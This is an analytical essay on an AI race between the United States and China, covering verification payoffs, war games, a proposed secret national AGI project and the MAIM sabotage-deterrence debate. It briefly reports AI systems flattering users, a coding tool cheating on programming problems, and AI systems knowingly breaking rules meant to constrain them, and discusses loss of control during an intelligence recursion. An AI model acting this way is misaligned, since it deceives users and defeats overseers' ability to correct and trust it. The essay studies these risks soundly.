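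Cooperation can be hard even in a trust dilemma, but it requires little trust under the payoffs Katzke and Futerman use as an illustration: 10 for mutual restraint, 1 for a mutual race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. (Their printed table appears to swap the last two, which would make restraint better whatever the rival did and contradict their text.) If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint pays when *p* is more than one in nine, or about 11 per cent, so a government with these preferences could be fairly sure that its rival was cheating and still do best to hold back.

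That low threshold comes from the mild penalty for being cheated. Many who want to race think being left behind would mean subjection. If holding back alone is therefore worth −100, restraint is worth 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*) and is the better choice only when *p* is above about 93 per cent. These figures are only an illustration, but they show a weak point in Katzke and Futerman's argument that verification can be far from perfect because mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race. The argument holds only if being cheated is not far worse than racing, and a decisive military advantage, which they assume for the sake of argument, could make being cheated far worse.

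The threshold is how confident a government must be that its rival is complying, and inspection is only one source of that confidence. Suppose the government must be 93 per cent sure, and inspectors never raise a false alarm. If it is 50 per cent sure beforehand, an inspection that finds nothing is enough only if the inspectors would catch a cheat at least about 92 per cent of the time. If it is 70 per cent sure beforehand, the required detection rate falls to about 82 per cent, and if it is 90 per cent sure, to about 32 per cent. Katzke and Futerman expect inspections to matter most at the beginning, when they establish trust that grows as both sides keep the agreement.

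Early detection also limits the damage from a rival's cheating. A state that discovers the cheating in time to restart its own programme may lose only a few months. If the payoff for holding back alone is −10 instead of −100, the confidence a state needs that its rival will also hold back falls from 93 to 58 per cent. An inspection system that misses some violations but finds the rest early may therefore be more useful than one that finds nearly all of them after the cheat has won.

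A state's decision to hold back also depends heavily on how dangerous it believes racing to be. In the advocates' payoffs with a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, a state needs to be about 90 per cent sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. With a 20 per cent risk, it needs to be only about 30 per cent sure. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States believes there is a 10 per cent chance that it will lose control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. A government concerned only with survival would then build it. If inspections reduced the estimated chance of China building it to 5 per cent, the same government would hold back.

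This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' result, because the two findings concern different kinds of information. In a trust dilemma, a state needs to know whether its rival is racing at all. In *Racing to the Precipice*, everyone is already racing, and the harm comes from learning that the rival is close behind. An agreement could provide the first kind of information while revealing little of the second. For example, it could let inspectors confirm that no training project exceeds a limit, but not measure how good each side's algorithms are. If the agreement collapsed, neither side would know exactly how close the race was. If both sides are racing without an agreement, publishing detailed comparisons of their progress could make them more careless.

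### What players do in war games

In none of the models that compare secrecy with openness can the laggard attack. In a 2016 model by Bas and Coe, which Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise, a strong state receives imperfect information about a rival that is arming. The estimated time until the rival finishes predicts preventive war better than the existence of its programme does. Openness about progress could therefore prevent an attack by showing that a rival is years from success, or provoke one by showing that it is months away.

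War games add human players, who may not act as a model predicts. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to build radically transformative AI, in which the runners-up regularly went to war. Its organisers reasoned that a trailing state will probably feel justified in attacking unless a treaty is already in place to protect its autonomy once the leader deploys its system. Players also tried to accumulate researchers, computing power and data. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed progress without stopping it, and made the situation less stable.

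Katzke and Futerman conclude that a known rival would tolerate an American lead only if it still thought it could win, which would require a dangerously close race. A lead wide enough to let the Americans take their time might provoke an attack, while a narrow one would tempt both sides to neglect safety. If this is right, openness about progress can make a race to a decisive weapon safe only if it comes with some assurance about what the winner will do.

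The evidence from that game is suggestive at best. It rests largely on observations by the people who ran the sessions, who had decided in advance how powerful the technology would be. Players who are told that the leader will soon be able to dominate everyone have a strong reason to attack, whether or not real governments would believe that claim. A game can reveal a course of action that planners had overlooked, but a few sessions cannot show how likely it is.

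Exercises with players on only one side have a further limit. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises called "Day After AGI". Participants receive a scenario in which an acute crisis for American security or the American economy is also a step towards a future transformed by AI. A simulated national security adviser then leads them through what it means and how to respond. The exercises can help officials find out what they would need to know about a foreign project and how prepared they are to act on it, but they cannot show how Chinese leaders would interpret the American response, because no participant is trying to advance China's interests.

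A better test of openness would run the same crisis many times and change only what the players know about their rival. The crisis games in *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), came closer to this design because they varied what players knew about a rival's military AI. But those games concerned AI that armed forces use in a crisis, where players worry mainly about what the rival can do now. In a race to superintelligence, players would also have to guess what the rival will be able to do next year and whether it is already too late to stop it.

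## The proposal for a secret national AGI project

Supporters of a closed American AI project agree that a close race is dangerous. They want to widen the American lead by stopping China from copying American work, then use the extra time to make the technology safe. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of AGI project, with a few hundred researchers at a secure site. The companies need not become government agencies, and in the essay *IV. The Project* he compares the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Such a project would be a secret parallel programme even if everyone knew it existed, because a rival could not see its progress.

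### The case for closing the laboratories

Aschenbrenner's argument starts with theft, because anyone who copies a model's weights gets the product of all the money and talent that went into it. He worries most that China could steal a model that can do AI research by itself and run many copies of it to build superintelligence, even if Chinese laboratories had been far behind.

He thinks stolen methods matter as much, and sooner. He estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, two years of secret methods are worth about ten times as much compute, and four years about a hundred times. He writes in *Lock Down the Labs* that American limits on chip exports perhaps triple the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories, so one year's leaked methods could cancel the benefit of those limits.

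Companies have too little reason to guard against theft. A security measure that slows research by 10 per cent puts a company behind its competitors, although the country would gain if every company adopted it. The government can also threaten leakers with prison and guard data centres like military bases, which companies cannot do. A security expert told Aschenbrenner that if China made stealing the weights its top priority, it would probably succeed even if companies made a crash effort to stop it. Only something like a government project could bring the risk below 10 per cent.

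The lead is also meant to leave room for safety work. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that with a two-year lead the United States could pause for six months at a critical stage, or move much of its compute from making AI more powerful to making it controllable. With a two-month lead it would have no such margin. Similarly, in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that can see its rival's progress takes more precautions the further ahead it is. But a leader can use its lead this way only if it knows it has one. If China made its own programme secret in response, the United States would have to guess at its rival's progress, as it once did with Soviet missiles.

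Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty would fail because a state that broke it might gain a decisive advantage within months. Nuclear arms control in the 1980s was more stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a violation could change little. He would offer China a deal later, once the United States was clearly going to win. China would get a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. But China would have to rely on a promise from a state that no longer needed its consent. The American plan of 1946 had a similar order of steps and the same weakness.

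The forum post *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* objects that armies depend on electricity, steel and computing, yet governments mostly buy these from private firms. It argues that nationalisation is costly and unnecessary for keeping secrets. The examples are better evidence that a government can buy what its armed forces need than they are for the claim about secrecy, because rivals acquired all of those technologies.

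### What Washington did with the idea

The proposal reached Congress in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI the first of its 32 recommendations. The commission, which advises Congress, asked for multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for a "DX" rating that would give the project priority for industrial supplies. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. The recommendation covers funding and priority but does not mention secrecy. It defines AGI as surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence.

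Washington has announced no national AGI project. The Trump administration and Congress were eager to outcompete China but preferred a light touch towards industry, according to Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 seeks "global dominance" largely by getting other countries to use American technology. It also supports open-weight models (which anyone can download), which is nearly the opposite of locking down the laboratories. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes White House adviser Sriram Krishnan calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". In December 2026 the leading American laboratories are still competing companies, although the date Aschenbrenner gave for their merger has not quite passed.

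### Whether China is running a crash programme

The case for a closed project assumes that a rival is also racing to build AGI. China announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, but its policies since then have mostly concerned using AI throughout the economy. Its main national strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer also reports that the government has made no concerted move to centralise compute, as a state-led AGI project would require.

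In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology, describes Chinese policymakers as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He means they see AI as a transformative technology, like computers or the internet, but are not organising their policy around a single end point. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do say they want to build AGI, but they have spent far less on it than American companies, partly because American export controls limit their supply of advanced chips.

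China could be hiding a programme, as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons work behind a civilian drug company. A crash AGI effort would be harder to hide because it would need a large share of the country's scarce advanced chips, and the companies that lost them would notice. The evidence that China had no such programme in mid-2026 is therefore fairly good, but it cannot show what China will do in 2028.

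Aschenbrenner did not claim that the programme existed. He wrote in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party was probably not yet convinced of AGI's importance, and predicted that it would "wake up". An American crash project could convince it. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique on an effective altruism forum, calls his forecast "performative", meaning it makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. A little evidence supports this. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant told Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, that the Action Plan's talk of a race for dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

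American companies have also helped spread the story of a race. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned American intelligence officers in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Anthropic uses the Chinese threat to argue for tighter chip controls, whereas Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by exporting its technology. Aschenbrenner later started an investment fund that buys into energy, chips and data centres.

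These interests do not prove the companies wrong. R. David Edelman, who joined Chan in the Brookings discussion, thinks that competition with America is more deeply rooted in Chinese policy than competition with China is in American policy. He also notes that estimates of the American lead range from three to 18 months. China can therefore stay close without a crash programme, and even the highest estimate is shorter than the two years Aschenbrenner wanted for safety. But the best evidence shows that China is a strong commercial and industrial competitor, not that it has a secret project that only another secret project could beat. The physicists who pressed for the original Manhattan Project also feared a rival that was not seriously trying to build a bomb.

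### What a rival would do about it

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that a rival that believed this would have a reason to attack if it could not keep up by stealing the results of an American project. If it could steal them, the project would gain America little. Better security therefore does not remove the danger, because it leaves the rival fewer ways to stay safe without using force.

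The rival might expect a cyberattack or a conventional strike on a few data centres to stay limited, because the United States would also want to avoid nuclear escalation. Katzke and Futerman point out that moving the work to a few guarded sites would make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

The United States could avoid this problem if it could hide the project, but they think that power use, construction, chip orders and the movements of researchers would reveal it. Aschenbrenner's plan would be especially visible because it includes a trillion-dollar computing cluster that would draw about 100 gigawatts, and Congress would have to approve the money. Secrecy could hide the project's progress but not its size. This may be the worst combination, because the rival would see that a huge project was under way but couldn't tell whether it was five weeks or five years from success.

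Aschenbrenner agrees with much of this. In Situational Awareness, he expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes and a temptation to disable a rival's computing clusters before that rival gets too far ahead. He concludes that America must win quickly and protect its data centres, while Katzke and Futerman conclude that both sides should hold back. They see the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it expected the other to.

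Their second objection is loss of control, which they think is most likely during the sudden growth in capability that a decisive advantage would require. Control methods that worked on weaker systems might then fail before researchers could replace them. Aschenbrenner answers that a lead would give researchers time to develop new ones. But fear of attack gives the project's leaders a reason to hurry even when the rival is far behind, because the project is most vulnerable in the months before it succeeds.

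The third objection concerns the domestic power that such a system would give the few people who control it. In a race, they would also build it quickly and without public input. Aschenbrenner replies that the alternative is to give the same power to the head of a company. He would rather trust courts, Congress and generals who refuse illegal orders, because these have restrained American governments for centuries. He is probably right that they are better tested than a company's board. But in Situational Awareness he also warns that a dictator with superintelligence could build an army of perfectly obedient robots and never fear a coup. An American president with the same army would not need the generals Aschenbrenner relies on to refuse illegal orders. Katzke and Futerman argue that the AI itself would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' orders, and they doubt that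 anyone could work out how to build such an AI during a race.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a scenario in which a government controls the project and proposes seven features to make it less dangerous. Such rules would be easier to enforce if outsiders could check them, so greater secrecy would make them less reliable.

### Whether the prize would be decisive

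Both Aschenbrenner's case and the fear of a preventive attack weaken if superintelligence cannot overcome nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks it could. He imagines sensors that find every submarine, millions of tiny drones that sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile.

James Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, replies that a threatened state would have many ways to respond. It could keep missile submarines in a large lake, such as Lake Baikal in Russia or Qinghai Lake in China, where foreign navies cannot follow. If missile defences became perfect, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's cities, as traffickers do with drugs. The owner of the AI would have to defeat all these measures at once.

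A huge economic lead would not be decisive either. North Korea has about 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon concludes that being first to AGI is not worth a panicked race or a preventive war, though he allows that it could matter in smaller conflicts. For instance, China might use better targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

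This is the strongest argument against the premise of a crash project, but it depends partly on rivals having time to respond. A state can build decoys and move its submarines only if it sees the threat coming. If it could not see how far a closed American project had got, it might take the most drastic precautions early, such as hiding nuclear devices in American cities. These would preserve deterrence but create new ways for a war to start by accident. A secret project could therefore be dangerous even if it never produced a working weapon.

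### Moving fast, and being seen

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about how fast AI should advance, but neither wants states to develop it in secret. Kreps argues that the greatest danger is in the "pre-AGI zone", when every government knows AGI is coming but cannot tell how close its rivals are. She compares this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She proposes getting through it quickly and visibly. Developers could let rivals follow their progress by sharing test results, the size of computing projects and some facts about new models, without publishing their code.

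Kreps also hopes that AGI will calm crises by forecasting how each side would interpret the other's moves. This is more speculative. As Fearon observes in the same volume, there is almost no real-world data for testing forecasts about nuclear war, so it would be hard to know whether an AI's forecasts were better than ours.

Brundage's evidence about competition comes from AI companies. These companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 outside testers usually had a few days to a few weeks to test one. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, and Anthropic's coding tool sometimes cheated on programming problems. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each say that the company may relax its safeguards if others do. Brundage expects competition between states to have worse results, including a "flash war" in which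 automated systems escalate a conflict before people can stop them.

Their dispute depends partly on when AGI will arrive. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable task that people do on them, better and more cheaply. Progress in 2026 fits his forecast much better than hers. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take skilled people. This length has grown exponentially for years.

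If the uncertain period will last only a few more years, speeding up would shorten it very little and leave less time for testing. Kreps's case for speed is therefore weak. Her case for visibility is stronger than when she made it, because progress is now so fast that a rival's estimate can be badly out of date within months.

### What the laboratories already keep to themselves

The most advanced American AI is already partly hidden, although no government project has made the laboratories secret. The companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, and outsiders learn about them mainly when a company chooses to announce a result.

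Even public models are becoming hard to assess. To find a model's limits with METR's method, testers need tasks the model cannot yet do, and skilled people have to do the same tasks for comparison. Each test costs more as the tasks get longer.

Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* in 2024 that the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their advances, although they had published nearly everything until a couple of years before. He credits better algorithms with at least half of AI's progress, so a government that only counts a rival's data centres can miss much of what the rival has achieved.

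Chinese companies are more open in one respect. DeepSeek and Alibaba release models with open weights, as the Brookings discussion notes, so Americans can run and test them. These tests show how good the released models are, but not what the companies have held back. American laboratories could give similar evidence without releasing weights by publishing test results for their internal models, which would show how fast they were improving but not how they did it. Such results might not reassure China, because a rival that learns it is falling behind faster than it thought may race harder or look for a way to slow the leader down.

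### Keeping secrets from states

This progress may be hidden from outsiders but visible to spies. Brundage cites a 2024 RAND study that found the leading companies were years away from reliably protecting themselves against the most capable state attackers. Hackers reportedly broke into OpenAI in 2023. In 2024 American authorities arrested a Chinese national on charges of stealing AI trade secrets from Google. Anthropic did not say until May 2025 that it could resist sophisticated non-state attackers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) judges that China and other powers have probably penetrated the laboratories already. None of these cases shows a state taking the weights of a leading model, and the companies may have improved their defences since. But a successful spy would leave little public evidence, and the known record gives no reason to assume a determined state would fail.

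Methods are harder to protect than weights. A company can keep its weights in a few guarded places, but according to a later RAND report, knowledge of how to build a model is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Aschenbrenner is more hopeful. He notes that some trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation, and he thinks only a few dozen people need to know the details of each breakthrough. But those firms mostly protect their secrets from competitors rather than from an intelligence service that can threaten an employee's family.

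Government control would improve security but not guarantee it. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) argues that protecting the model weights from foreign states would require unprecedented security. Soviet spies infiltrated Los Alamos even though the town was guarded and left off maps. A modern project would also depend on foreign hardware. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that components from existing suppliers could give China hidden access to the data centres. Moving those supply chains to America would take years.

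Strict security would also reduce the lead it was meant to protect. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a forum post, predicts that security strong enough to keep out states would slow research a great deal, including research on safety. Katzke and Futerman add that constant surveillance might keep the best scientists away. If security slowed research by only the 10 per cent that Aschenbrenner uses as an example, a five-year project would finish about six months late. That delay would be worth accepting if it prevented a theft that wiped out a two-year lead, but not if the secrets leaked anyway.

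The United States could guard its weights and methods closely and still let others see the scale of its projects and the capabilities of its models. Brundage thinks Washington and Beijing might agree on a minimum standard of security, since neither wants terrorists or smaller states to steal the most powerful models. Combining security with openness in this way would keep the best part of Aschenbrenner's proposal, its security, without hiding how close the project was to success. A rival would still have a motive to interfere, however. If it could no longer steal the results, it could try to sabotage the work, and damaging a data centre may be easier than copying what is inside it.

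## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

The best-known proposal for managing the danger that rivals will sabotage each other's AI projects is to use that threat as a deterrent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Under MAIM, a state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would have to expect its rivals to disable its project before it succeeded. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI.

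### Why a rival would interfere

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such a project would threaten a rival whether or not the leading state kept control of its superintelligence. A state in control could overwhelm everyone else, as the Conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs, and an AI outside its control would itself be the danger. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that a promise of peaceful use would not help, because Russia, for example, would not trust American assurances.

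*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes deterrence mainly to prevent an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AI systems design their own successors without human researchers. This could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. People would also have the least oversight at this stage, so even the leader's allies would have reason to worry.

Rivals would respond by climbing an escalation ladder, from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities, which could reach targets unrelated to AI. The lower steps give the other side a chance to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are vulnerable to these attacks because data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of advanced chips for months or years. A developer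 that tried to fix these weaknesses quickly would fall behind its competitors.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return. A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* helps to show why this logic does not transfer directly to AI. Suppose a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy with probability π, and the attacker suffers damage *D* if it fails. Leaving aside the cost of preparing the strike, it pays only if the gain from winning is more than

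(1 − π)*D* / π

If *D* is 1,000, the gain must exceed 1,000 when the strike has an even chance of success, and 9,000 when its chance is one in ten. Both sides are safer when retaliation is more certain and more severe. But a state that has lost a race to superintelligence may be unable to retaliate, so its threat has to take effect before the race ends. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference, describing MAIM as pre-emption and comparing it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development.

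Hendrycks and colleagues think states can already cripple one another's AI projects and will be tempted to do so. They say they are not advocating attacks, and they suggest ways to make the situation less volatile. Rivals would discuss which activities they find intolerable and how they would respond. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few civilians, and would avoid hardening their projects in ways that looked like preparation for a rush to build superintelligence. They would also accept inspections, so that they did not have to judge one another's projects from espionage alone. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this arrangement would last for some years, until states could replace it with one based on dependable verification.

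### Two ways to misread a project

MAIM assumes that rivals run separate programmes, and it can work only if those programmes are open. Secrecy weakens two expectations that a state must hold for a threat to deter it: that others will notice if it crosses the line, and that they will leave it alone if it doesn't. Without the second expectation, the state gains nothing by holding back.

Jason Ross Arnold's AI Frontiers article on MAIM's observability problem describes two errors that could follow. In one, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. The United States sabotages a harmless project, and China may retaliate. In the other, American spies miss a powerful new design for AI models, and China reaches superintelligence unopposed. The second error has a mild precedent. In January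 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

Secrecy makes both errors more likely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 15 of every 100 large foreign AI projects are dangerous bids for dominance and the rest are harmless. An attack always stops a project, but the damage it does and the risk of war make it a tenth as harmful as letting a dangerous project succeed. Attacking is then worthwhile whenever the chance that a project is dangerous exceeds 10 per cent.

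| | Open projects | Hidden projects |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous projects that analysts flag | 80% | 40% |
| Share of harmless projects that analysts flag | 10% | 20% |
| Chance that a flagged project is dangerous | 59% | 26% |
| Chance that an unflagged project is dangerous | 4% | 12% |

When projects are open, the government attacks only those its analysts flag, and about four in ten of these attacks hit a harmless project. When projects are hidden, even an unflagged one is more than 10 per cent likely to be dangerous, which is above the threshold for attacking. The government therefore attacks them all, and a rival cannot avoid attack by holding back. If an attack had only a 50 per cent chance of working, the threshold would rise to 20 per cent. The government would then spare the unflagged projects, including 9 of the 15 dangerous ones.

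Arnold adds that if each side expects the other to attack as soon as it suspects a breakthrough, each has a reason to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that their proposal does not create the problem, since Americans badly misjudged Soviet forces without any such doctrine.

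The threat of sabotage could make programmes harder to see, because a state that expects an attack has good reason to hide its work. Arnold thinks it might also spread false information to make its progress look slower. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the opposite, because they think states would rather let rivals watch their projects than enter an all-out race. Iraq's record in the 1990s counts against this view, because the threat of attack did not stop it from obstructing inspectors. But the United States and China are more evenly matched, so unlike Iraq, each could demand access in return.

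### Where to draw the line

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. A state must be unable to get what it wants without crossing a line, and its rivals must be able to monitor that line and make clear where it is. They must also have the means and the will to carry out their threat. The threatened harm must outweigh the gain from crossing the line, and the threatened state's leaders must take both into account.

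MIRI considers the red line for sabotage the weakest part of MAIM. An AI-driven recursion might be over before anyone outside could identify it and respond. Companies also approach the line in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. A model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too, whatever its makers intended, and developers can add abilities after training that they did not foresee when they began.

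The problem of small steps has become more pressing since MIRI described it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung wrote that the early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably already visible, because AI coding agents now play a crucial part in building AI. If so, AI development has begun to approach the line without any single event that a rival could have treated as the moment to act.

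Hendrycks and Khoja answer the objection about speed by saying that most projections put months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence does not need exact lines. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, but they have never said how destructive it would have to be. Nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Governments could make their lines clearer through regular talks. If talks failed, an early, limited act of sabotage would show that a rival had crossed one.

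The cyberattack example shows that a vague threat can work when the event itself is obvious, as a national blackout would be. A company's move from AI-assisted research to fully autonomous research is hard to see from outside because it happens on the company's own computers. Covert sabotage would also be a poor way to send a warning, because developers might blame a failed training run on their own mistakes or suspect the wrong country. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on anyone knowing who carried out an attack. An anonymous attack may still do its damage, but it is of little use as a warning if the recipient does not know who sent it or why.

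MIRI also finds the argument for inspection circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections, but without inspections a state may be unable to tell when to carry out the threat. It could threaten something else the rival values until the rival admits inspectors, but MIRI likens that to blackmail and expects states to resist it. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with the spying that intelligence services already do and add inspections later. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are much harder to infiltrate than American ones. If he is right, relying on spying first would probably favour China, which would then have less reason to open its laboratories in exchange for access to American ones.

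MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can monitor these more easily, and states would have more time to respond to a violation. States would also forgo some of the benefits of advanced AI, which MIRI accepts because it wants to prevent such systems from being built at all. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that better transparency could support earlier lines with wider safety margins. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the articles' titles suggest, and is mainly over how far AI should advance before the threat applies.

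### Whether sabotage would stop anything

A state that saw the danger clearly might still be unable to remove it through sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that owners can rebuild data centres or move their training to other sites, and that future projects might be spread out or well protected. MIRI adds that developers can restore a copy of the model saved before the sabotage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

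*Refining MAIM* also draws on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which the American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other in secret. Both sides kept developing AI, but more slowly. MIRI acknowledges that the sample is small. The exercises were less violent than the war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, in which the runners-up regularly went to war.

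Delaying the leader might be enough. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article argues that the weaker state is in danger only if the gap becomes large. Stealing the leader's model weights would therefore count as maiming, because it closes the gap. On this view, the laggard needs to delay the leader only by the length of its lead, which recent estimates put at 18 months or less. But it would have to keep doing so, and if it succeeded, the two would be almost level and would both know it. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, that is when competitors take the fewest precautions. To avoid this, MAIM would have to slow both projects as well as keep them level.

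The threat may also give a state no reason to stop. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) observed that a state which halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to finish first. MIRI similarly concludes that a threat to the project alone is unlikely to outweigh the prospect of world dominance. The threat would therefore have to include wider punishment, which is more likely to lead to war.

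Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined state. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research. It might choose safer methods if a recursion was most likely to provoke sabotage. Ignoring every warning would also reveal its intentions. This is a good argument that threats can slow a race, but it leaves the hardest case, a state that will not stop, to the top of the escalation ladder, where the risk of war is greatest.

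### Whether anyone would dare

Most people regard training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous, which Wildeford and Delaney think makes the threat of sabotage hard to believe. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American dominance than to attack American data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja use the 2018 statement to show that vague threats work, but it also counts against MAIM, since a threat that protects the power grid could protect data centres too.

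Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments understand what is at stake. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. Intelligence and cyber agencies also routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, so they could be ready well before political leaders had made up their minds.

In the most recent assessment, Rendall and colleagues are uncertain whether a state would go to war to stop a rival's AI development. They expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as it remains theoretical, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and they think a state might take that risk again if its rival were about to gain a decisive advantage.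 An attack would be especially likely if the rival's AI were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion.

Sabotage might also start a war over an older dispute. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war. If interrupting the chip supply is one of the easier ways to slow a rival, a supposedly limited act of sabotage could involve Taiwan, where the two powers are already closest to fighting.

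### Resilience as an alternative

Rehman and colleagues object mainly that MAIM would make each side watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, creating "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this confuses self-defence with aggression, because the state that seeks total dominance is the one acting unilaterally. They argue that the real alternative to MAIM is a hidden, heavily protected race, which would be more likely to cause panic.

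Wildeford and Delaney describe that alternative without quite endorsing it. The United States could promise massive retaliation for any attack, harden its projects and make its progress hard to judge. They call this risky, but say it preserves the possibility of a decisive American victory and is not obviously more dangerous than MAIM would be without clear lines.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an early 2026 essay, Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. MAD kept the peace because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM would make readiness to strike first a permanent policy. He also doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons.

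He proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" instead. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on Chinese progress, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and make its data centres and society better able to withstand attacks and accidents. In April, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) proposed a similar strategy in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. It would make American AI harder to disrupt and prepare defences against new military uses of AI by rivals, without trying to win the race or slow it.

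Mazarr bases his proposal on the belief that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. Scientific discoveries need testing and factories take time to build, so no single advance would give one state complete dominance. He expects a series of smaller dangers, such as terrorists using AI or systems escaping control, and he thought the first might come within months. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations published in August 2026, after a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. This fits the accumulation of incidents that Mazarr expects, but it does not rule out a sudden leap to superintelligence.

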